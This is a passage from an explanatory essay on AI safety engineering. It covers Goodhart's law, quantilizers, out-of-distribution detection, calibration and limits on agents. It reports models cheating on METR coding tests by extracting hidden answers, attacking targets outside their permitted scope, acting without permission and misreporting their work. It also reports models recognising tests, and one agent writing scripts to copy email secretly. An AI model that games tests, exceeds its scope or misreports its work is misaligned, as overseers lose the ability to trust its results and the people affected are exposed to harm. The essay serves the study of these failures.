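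Some of the loss is purely statistical. Let a plan's measured score be *M* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value and *E* is the error in the measurement. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread, the expected true value of a plan that scores *m* is

E[V | M = m] = m/2

Someone who picks the top scorer from 1,000 plans can expect a measured score of about 4.6 standard deviations of *V* and a true value of about 2.3, so half of the apparent gain is error. The choice is still good, and searching more plans would improve it. People who rely on a flawed measure of this kind therefore get less than they expected but aren't harmed.

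Harm becomes likely when a few options score very well for reasons unrelated to their value. Suppose a developer generates many candidate programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests. One candidate in 100,000 reads the test answers from a file and gets a perfect score, which no other kind of candidate achieves. If the developer generates 100 candidates, there is about a 0.1% chance of keeping a program that reads the answers. With a million candidates, the developer will almost certainly keep one. The larger search also finds better programs that don't read the answers, but the developer discards them because they score lower.

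A measure can also leave out something people care about. Ren and colleagues repeat a well-known argument that a system optimising some variables will often set extreme values for those its objective leaves out. If a self-driving car's score covers journey time and passenger comfort but not the space the car gives cyclists, the best-scoring car may pass very close to them. A car that was worse at optimising its score would leave more room by accident.

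Goodhart's law therefore counts against the idea that better performance makes a system safer. A more capable system makes fewer random errors, but it is also better at exploiting errors in its goal. It may understand what its designers meant and not only what they measured, but understanding a rule doesn't make a system follow it, as the contrast between the ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI results illustrates.

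### Quantilizers

If strong optimisation of a flawed measure is dangerous, designers could limit how strongly a system optimises. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016).

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those competent people take when given the task. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability. Then it picks one of them at random, weighted by their original probabilities. With *q* = 0.01 and 1,000 equally likely solutions from human programmers, a quantilizer would keep the ten best and pick one at random. With *q* = 1 it would imitate the programmers, and as *q* approaches zero it would behave like an ordinary maximiser, which always takes the top-scoring action.

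Write γ(a) for the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that survive had a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer has to divide each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets zero. (If an action sits on the boundary, only part of its probability survives.) For every action, then,

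Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which must never be negative. Nobody needs to know what *c* is. The expected harm under the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as great.

Suppose one in a million of the trusted programmers' solutions would wipe a company's records. Set *c* to 1 for those solutions and 0 for the rest, so that expected harm is just the probability of a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, that probability is at most

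0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The worst case occurs when every disastrous solution also gets a top score. If disasters are equally common among good and bad scorers, the probability stays at one in a million. A maximiser offers no such protection, because if the top-scoring solution happens to be a disastrous one, it will choose it every time.

Taylor also proved that no other method can achieve a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee for every possible kind of harm. Any better-scoring method would have to choose some action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, and the guarantee would fail if that action were the only harmful one.

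The guarantee does not protect against common misbehaviour. If 1% of the trusted programmers cheat on tests, and cheating earns top marks, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may cheat every time. The formula's upper bound on the probability of cheating is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

The bound also depends on knowing the trusted distribution. In practice, a designer would probably train a model to imitate people, and the model could be wrong about rare actions. If it assigned a probability of one in 10,000 to a disaster that people cause only once in a million attempts, the bound would weaken to one in 100.

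The risk adds up over repeated decisions. A quantilizer that makes 1,000 such decisions a day, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, can expect a disaster every ten days, whereas the trusted programmers would take nearly three years to cause one. Suppose instead that a disaster requires two bad choices in a row, and that a programmer makes each, independently, once in 1,000 tries, so that both occur once in a million. A quantilizer that picks each step separately could make each bad choice one time in ten and cause the disaster one time in 100. If it chose the whole plan at once, the limit would again be one in 10,000.

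The harm of each action must also stay the same when a machine takes it. One investor can usually sell shares in a bank without consequences, but if thousands of copies of a system sell on the same morning, they may start a panic. The trusted record would not include that harm, because no single investor could cause it.

Finally, the bound limits harm but doesn't ensure much benefit. A quantilizer can't do anything that the trusted people would never do, and with *q* = 0.01 it chooses any action at most 100 times as often as they would. If only one research plan in a billion leads to a cure, the quantilizer will almost certainly miss it. Soares, who wants systems strong enough to be useful, would consider that a serious loss. Still, quantilizers let a designer choose how much performance to give up for a known limit on harm, which a rule of "make it perform better" doesn't allow.

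### One record, two readings

Goodhart's law also makes it harder to tell how well a system performs. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR usually measures this by the 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

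METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR does not consider any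 of the three estimates robust.

The same record can therefore support opposite claims. Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the lower figure, as Transformer points out, but far ahead of anything METR could reliably measure on the higher one. The higher figure reflects some skill, since finding a hidden answer can be difficult, but it doesn't mean that Sol could do 270 hours of work without cheating. A customer who wants working software gains nothing from a system that is only good at finding out what the tests expect.

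Performance alone is an awkward basis for judging whether a system is safe, because an evaluator must first decide which successes count, and that requires specifying what the system must not do. This is fairly easy for crash data, because a car can't avoid injuring people by finding the answers to a test. An agent with access to its own test environment might pass that way, so the evaluator has to set rules about its limits before measuring its performance.

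METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. It also thinks that limited capability currently does more than alignment to keep the risk of a catastrophic loss of control low. If so, improving a model's performance without improving its behavior removes some of the existing protection.

### Staying within scope

Later in 2026, testers compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, and reached conflicting conclusions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found in September that Astra carried out attacks outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

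AISI ran these tests before Astra's public release and without the cyber classifiers that should block such activity, so the rates don't predict how often a customer would see this behaviour. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for it. Unclear instructions can't explain all of this behaviour, since Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets after AISI had spelled out what was in scope. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

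OpenAI reports the opposite ranking. After one of the year's real incidents, it built a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

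Both sets of results can be accurate, because the models faced different situations. One possible explanation is that OpenAI understood the failures behind its own test and had already trained Astra to avoid similar ones. Such training is worthwhile, but it would make a score of zero weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. AISI also found past incidents useful for designing tests, and it calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent open problem. Greater capability alone can't explain why the two models' ranking reverses between the tests.

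Better performance can conflict with staying in scope, as it did in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company shelved the planned October release because, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and misreported what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to try something forbidden when every permitted method has failed.

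Results from November suggest little change since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which says the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That worry is reasonable, but confirming it would take evidence of worse behaviour outside tests.

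AI models have become more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which AISI asked models to break into a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer Astra typically took 15.4 hours and the older one 42.6. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching the network, so a real company might have stopped the attacks.

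The models had permission to attack this network, so their success is not evidence that they would exceed their scope elsewhere. But the ability to break into a network increases the harm they could do if they did exceed it. Sol could not have broken into a network like this one even if it had tried, while either Astra model might. Even if OpenAI is right that Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol, Astra poses more risk if its average lapse does more than twice as much damage as Sol's.

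## Can departures from normal operation be detected?

A limit protects people only if something detects when the system reaches it. A drone's guard can read the aircraft's position from a navigation unit, but no instrument measures whether a street scene or an X-ray resembles those in a model's training data. A deviation is a departure of inputs or behaviour from what engineers built and tested the system for. During a deviation, the system may keep giving confident answers and the fallback may never start.

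### Why average error is not enough

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney of IBM defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk means that people know how likely each outcome is and can calculate the expected harm, while epistemic uncertainty means that they know the probabilities only partly or not at all.

Standard machine learning deals with risk alone. Developers collect *m* examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and a correct answer *yᵢ*, and look for the model *h* with the lowest average error:

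R(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *L* measures how wrong a prediction is. Varshney points out that the training examples may come from a different population from the one the model will serve. Even if the population is the same, the examples may include very few cases of some kinds. Suppose 10 of 10,000 chest scans are of children. Getting all ten wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the model's average error, so training does little to correct those mistakes. If the data contain no children at all, the model's answers for them depend entirely on assumptions built into the learning method.

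An average over many cases is also a poor predictor of a model's results at a clinic that will use it on a handful of patients. Varshney thinks these problems matter most in consequential uses such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing. A website that chooses which news story to show first can test its choices on billions of clicks, and a bad choice does little harm.

Under his definition, people can make a system safer without changing it, by learning more about it. But testing can also reveal a fault, which lowers the uncertainty and raises the estimated risk, and the definition doesn't say how to weigh the two. Habli avoids this problem by treating uncertainty as a matter of how confident anyone can be that the risk is acceptable. In practice, a system fares worse under both definitions if nobody has tested it in the conditions where it will be used.

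### Four strategies

Varshney borrows four strategies from safety engineering and applies them to machine learning.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship designer can do this by avoiding hydrogen, and a model developer can do it by leaving out information that has no causal link to the outcome. A pneumonia model that gets no information about which hospital an X-ray came from can't use the hospital as a shortcut. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that explaining a complex model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule that produces the predictions.

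*Safety reserves* allow for conditions that turn out worse than expected. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for a model's expected error under them, and R*(θ) for the error of the best model for those conditions. The developer picks the model with the smallest worst-case shortfall:

max over θ of (R(h, θ) − R*(θ))

Suppose model A misreads 2% of road signs in clear weather and 20% in fog, model B misreads 4% and 10%, and the best achievable rates are 2% and 8%. A falls short of the best rate by up to 12 percentage points and B by only 2, so the developer picks B. If one day in 20 is foggy, A has the lower average error, at 2.9% against 4.3%, but B is the better choice for someone who doesn't know how often it will be foggy.

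*Safe fail* means that the system stays safe when it can't do its job, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. The machine-learning version is the reject option, where a model gives no prediction and passes the case to a person.

*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the system's core functions, such as audits and training. Varshney suggests designing machine-learning software to warn non-specialists about mistakes in choosing training data or setting up an evaluation.

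Leaving out a misleading clue or choosing the more cautious model helps even if nobody notices a deviation, but the reject option helps only if something detects it.

### Out-of-distribution detection

An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different population from the training data. To build a detector, a developer first trains a classifier as usual and chooses a score S(x) that is meant to be higher when an input *x* resembles the training data. One common score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any category. Another gets lower as the classifier's internal features for *x* get farther from the average features of the nearest category. For a single feature *e* with average μ and standard deviation σ, that distance is (e − μ)²/σ².

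Next, the developer scores some normal inputs that the classifier did not train on and sets a threshold λ so that, say, 95% of them score above it. In use, the detector flags any input for which

S(x) < λ

and the flag can start a fallback.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures what it should. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has some of those features, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. The classifier may also be uncertain about a normal photograph that contains both a cat and a dog, which would cause a false alarm.

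Li and colleagues trained one network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance score gave an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input looks less familiar than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In a larger test with 14 image classifiers, they set thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. Scores that use the classifier's outputs missed over 60% of abnormal images on average. In a similar test on text, these scores missed more than 90% of abnormal inputs.

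The obvious remedies don't solve the problem. One is to train a classifier on examples of abnormal inputs. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognised bottles and cans as abnormal but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy is to train several models and flag inputs on which they disagree. But models tend to agree more as their training data grow, even though a strange input remains just as strange. Larger models improve detection, but slowly. On the hardest image set, a detector using features from a very large model still had an AUROC below 0.95, even when it was trained on examples of the abnormal images.

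Li and colleagues call the whole approach misconceived. Even so, a detector that catches only 40% of abnormal images can add to a system's other protections. But a safety case can't rest on the assumption that such detectors will catch the departures that matter.

 

They can add to a system's other protections, but a safety case can't assume that they will notice what matters.

A more accurate model does not necessarily come with better detection, either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier that differed only in their training. No detector was best across all versions. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the standard version, which labels about 76% of images correctly, and then declined slightly among the more accurate versions.

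A developer therefore has to choose a detector for each model, usually without knowing which deviations will occur. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, predict a shortlist of suitable detectors from the geometry of the model's internal features. On a type of network they had not used to fit the predictor, the shortlist fell short of the best possible choice by 55–80% less than the strongest single detector did. This slightly overstates the method's advantage, because they score each shortlist by its best member, which a developer would still have to identify.

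### Abstaining when confidence is low

The reject option needs a rule for when to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs *C*, a doctor's review costs *r*, and the doctor is always right. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the model should abstain when

p < 1 − r/C

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 and a review carries a penalty of 5, the model should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

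The rule fails if the model's stated confidence is wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. With the costs above, the rule would have let the model answer at an expected cost of 18 per question, even though a review would have cost 5.

Varshney warns that a classifier's confidence is least meaningful where training data are sparse. Confidence is usually low near the boundary between two categories. Where there were many training examples, the boundary lies where the categories really overlap. Elsewhere its position may be little more than a guess, so being far from it is no reason for confidence. He recommends always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person. This is practical for patient records, where software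 can count earlier patients with the same combination, but much harder for images.

Passing a case to a person also takes time, which, as Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI*, emergency braking doesn't allow.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate.

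Suppose a hospital has 99 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses that its model did not train on. For each of these calibration cases, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For *n* calibration cases and an error level α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

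With 99 cases and an error level of 10%, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the hospital uses the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.8.

For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.8, which means the model gives it a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30% and everything else less than 20%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The hospital could ask a doctor to look at any X-ray whose set is empty or contains more than one diagnosis.

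The coverage guarantee, for a new case with input *X*, correct answer *Y* and prediction set C(X), is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

It assumes that the new case resembles the calibration cases in the sense that all 100 scores were equally likely to come in any order, which statisticians call exchangeability. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct diagnosis whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time if no scores are tied.

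The 90% is an average over patients and over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true coverage for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. If a tenth of the patients are children, the prediction sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of adults and only 45% of children and still average 90%.

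A new disease violates the assumption completely. If the model has no category for the disease, no set for a patient who has it can contain the right diagnosis. If a fifth of patients have the disease and coverage for the rest stays at 90%, overall coverage falls to 72%, and the sets may still be as small as before, suggesting the same certainty.

The same reasoning can set a detector's threshold. If the hospital scores 99 normal X-rays for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm whenever a new one scores higher than the 95th smallest of these, only 5% of normal X-rays will cause an alarm. The hospital has no similar guarantee about how many abnormal X-rays the detector will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of them in advance.

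### When most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 5% can still be far too high. Take a detector that catches 95% of abnormal inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones, and suppose 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are abnormal and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

95/(95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

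Staff would check about 53 false alarms for every real one and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on how common abnormal inputs are. If 1 input in 10 is abnormal, about 68% of the same detector's alarms are right. As Krumpl and colleagues note, the share of abnormal inputs in use is unknown, so a hospital can't tell from a good benchmark score how many of its alarms to believe.

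Counting alarms over many inputs can help detect departures from normal operation. In 1,000 normal inputs, this detector would raise about 50 alarms, give or take 7. If a tenth of the inputs became abnormal, it would raise about 140, a clear increase. But if only one of the 1,000 were abnormal, the expected number would rise only from 50 to 51. The detector can therefore reveal a change that affects many inputs, such as a hospital's new scanner, much more easily than it can identify a single unusual patient.

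### Tests under realistic shift

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor for groups of inputs. D3M aims to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model worse, and it doesn't need to be given the correct answers while the model is in use.

D3M learns a range of plausible versions of the model's final layer. For a group of inputs, it samples predictions from these versions and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model. Nguyen and colleagues first repeat this on many groups of normal inputs. D3M then raises an alarm when a new group's disagreement rate is higher than that of 90% of the normal groups, so about one normal group in ten causes a false alarm.

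They tested it and an earlier method, Detectron, on three changes known to make models worse. Detectron needs the original training data and extra training during use. The figures are the share of trials in which each method detected the change.

| Change | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
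| A newly collected set of similar photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Both methods detected the change in tissue slides quickly, but they often needed 50 inputs or more to detect the other two changes. D3M's results on heart patients varied widely between runs, which probably explains why it did worse with 20 inputs than with 10. A third method detected the change in heart patients 98% of the time with 50 inputs but the change in photographs only 4% of the time, so a good result on one kind of shift is weak evidence that a method will detect another.

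Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 did about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance fell and the monitors detected the drop.

A strange input doesn't always cause a failure. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests on robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers changed the objects, their positions or the surroundings. Detectors that looked for unfamiliar scenes gave very uneven results, apparently because the robots sometimes succeeded in those scenes. The best method, which measures the model's uncertainty, had an average AUROC of 0.866. Its balanced accuracy,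 the average of its accuracy on failed attempts and on successful ones, was 76%. On one set of tasks with moved objects, its AUROC was only 0.640.

Related methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data without using the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten such methods, using 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of shifted data. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial blurring or noise, but none could handle all the changes that occur in real use.

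### Do language models know when they are wrong?

For language models, the simplest detector is the confidence a model states in its answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) published their plan in advance, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

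The models were more overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they had to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and a minimum age, and state how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the correct age. When the guess had to be within one year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. Their confidence therefore fell too little on hard questions, where users most need a warning. Models designed to reason before answering did better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the others.

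Results for newer models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. It used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random baseline. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, these five must have been badly overconfident in many of their wrong answers.

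In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), no model was well calibrated on proofs, and the best three had average errors of 0.12 to 0.13. However, GPT-5.2's confidence was almost exactly right when it was near its maximum. A user could reasonably set a high confidence threshold for that model on such tasks, but the same threshold would be unsafe for most of the others.

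A user who knows that a model is overconfident can try to correct for it, provided that the model tends to be more confident in good answers than in bad ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after checks, its average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The design alone was likely to produce some overconfidence, because choosing problems by their estimated chances favours those that the model has overestimated.

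The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes its standard error is about 0.1. In the question-answering audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was less useful. When the evidence was buried, the model stated a confidence for 123 answers. It put 118 of them between 90 and 100, and about 81% of those 118 were right. A user could lower all those figures to 81% but would still have little idea which answers were wrong.

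Models may also answer questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, now more than a year old, on questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them 24% worse on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem can't be solved but don't indicate this in their answers. This suggests that examining a model's internals could reveal some errors that aren't apparent from its stated confidence.

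### Changes that don't show in the inputs

On this evidence, current methods can detect a large change that affects many inputs, usually within a few dozen cases. They are much less reliable for subtle changes and for single rare inputs, especially when a new kind of object shares the features a model relies on. A model's stated confidence can help people decide what to check first, but a confident answer from a language model may still be wrong.

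Some deviations can't be detected from a model's inputs alone. Suppose a model recommends antibiotics from patients' symptoms and test results, and a common bacterium becomes resistant to one of the drugs. The patients look the same as before, so familiarity scores and stated confidence don't change, but the recommendation is now wrong. Rueß and Burton list such shifts over time among the reasons designers can't fully specify an open environment in advance.

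The hospital can find this change only by checking outcomes. If it follows up 100 randomly chosen patients a week and the expected number of failed treatments rises from 5 to 15, staff would probably notice within a week or two. These checks take time and money, and some patients receive the wrong drug before anyone notices the change.

### Anomalies, near misses and redesign

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, assumes that some deviations will get past every detector. In his 2025 conference talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, he follows Leveson in treating safety as a control problem. The controller includes the organisations that build and run a system and the regulators who oversee them. The controller must handle disturbances such as staff cuts and unfamiliar surroundings.

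He proposes measuring how well it is coping by counting the anomalies that people or machines detect and the near misses. Both can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone, and both accumulate faster than accidents. If a fleet has 100 near misses for every crash, its operator can learn from about 100 near misses before the first crash.

Near misses with known hazards are fairly easy to record, because a monitor can report whenever the system enters the safety margin around one.

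Dietterich is more concerned about near misses that no margin reveals. Suppose a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, and the car passes her at just over two metres. Its records show no violation, but it would have come too close if she hadn't moved. To count this as a near miss, software has to estimate what would have happened without the jump. Dietterich says that Judea Pearl's theory of causality provides the formal basis for such estimates, but that AI still needs methods for making them.

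He describes anomaly detection as mature, at least in computer vision, but accepts that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this overstates the maturity of detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. The indicators can also mislead. A rise in detected anomalies may mean that the surroundings have changed or that the operator has installed a better detector, and a count of zero may mean only that the detector misses the problem. An operator could check by introducing known anomalies and counting how many the detector finds, but this wouldn't test it on kinds that nobody has thought of.

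Detection is useful only if someone can act on it. Dietterich argues that engineers make systems robust to known hazards, often while cutting cost and weight, and that this can leave a design fragile when an unknown hazard appears. He borrows the safety researcher David Woods's idea that a resilient system is "poised to adapt". To Dietterich, this means treating the original design as one path among many and keeping the rest of the design process available, with tools that let engineers return to it quickly.

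If robotaxis start having near misses at a new kind of roadworks, for instance, the operator should still have the engineers, test scenarios and records of rejected designs needed to change the software. Until the new version is ready, the operator can narrow the operating domain and send the cars around the roadworks.

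## Can limits be set and held for general-purpose systems?

A robotaxi's limits consist of places, speeds and weather, so its operator can send it around the roadworks. An agent built on a language model may repair a program in the morning and book flights in the afternoon, so its limits have to specify instead which tools, data and accounts it can use, and how much money and time.

Some US banks now limit their agents in this way. According to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, they have restricted what their agents can access, how long they can run and how much work they can do. They also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent. Disconnecting an agent could interrupt loan processing or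 fraud checks, so its fallback, like an aircraft's, may have to do more than stop. The banks are testing other ways to keep that work going.

### The limits on a coding agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to repair the software that handles refunds. The shop can write five limits exactly.

| Limit | Rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent may edit files and run tests, and nothing else | A permitted tool may do more than the shop realises |
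| Data | It may read the refund code but no customer records | The code it writes will later run with access to those records |
| Accounts | Its account can propose changes but not publish them | The person who approves a change may miss a fault |
| Spending | It may use up to $40 of computing per task | A cheap action can do expensive damage |
| Time | It must stop after four hours | Four hours is a long time for fast software |

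Conventional software can enforce all five without any knowledge of why the agent acts as it does. For the spending limit, let *B* be the budget, *s* the amount already spent and *c* the most that the next action could cost. The guard allows the action only if

B − s − c ≥ 0

If the agent has spent $37.50 of its $40 and the next action could cost $3, the left side is −0.50, so the guard blocks the action, saves the work and stops the agent. The car's guard has to brake early for much the same reason.

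No such formula exists for "do nothing deceptive". The agent can truthfully report that every test passes whether it repaired the fault or deleted the failing test. Whether the report deceives anyone depends on what the agent left out and what the reader will conclude, and a guard that counts files and dollars measures neither. The shop could forbid the agent to delete tests. This rule is exact, but it keeps outdated tests in place and still lets the agent rewrite a test so that it can't fail. More rules would close some of these gaps, but a capable agent might find others, as Goodhart's law predicts.

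The shop could also have a second model read the agent's work and estimate how likely the report is to mislead. This is worth doing, but like any detector, the second model would miss some misleading reports and flag some that aren't misleading.

Vague rules like this one matter because the exact ones apply only to the agent's own actions. The code it writes will run long after the agent has stopped, on machines it cannot access. If a reviewer approves a change that pays some refunds twice, the shop loses money even though the agent has kept within all five limits.

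### Why the engineers' method breaks down

Lee and colleagues describe the assumptions behind a traditional safety case, nearly all of which generative AI and agents undermine. Engineers design an aircraft's controls, for example, to a precise specification, and the same inputs produce the same outputs. Engineers can also look for hazards systematically, for instance with a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Once the controls pass, the safety argument mostly remains valid until somebody changes the design.

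General-purpose systems have no fixed task. Developers find out what a language model can do only after they have trained it. The refund agent has a task only because the shop gave it one. The underlying model can probably also write a persuasive email or look for security flaws, and the shop's specification covers neither. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so evaluators compare the model with whatever people used before. Lee and colleagues point out that the earlier system may never have been certified either.

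No one can list all of a general-purpose system's hazards in advance, so fault trees, which each start from a specified accident, can't cover them all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed and that staff saw while trying out a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring some access.

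A stranger case came to light in November. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It wrote them after its context, the text it was working from, was reset, and it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training intended to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure created a hazard that few analysts would have thought to list.

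Behaviour also shifts with context. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from its prompts, tools, documents and users' habits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A result from one set-up may therefore be badly wrong for another.

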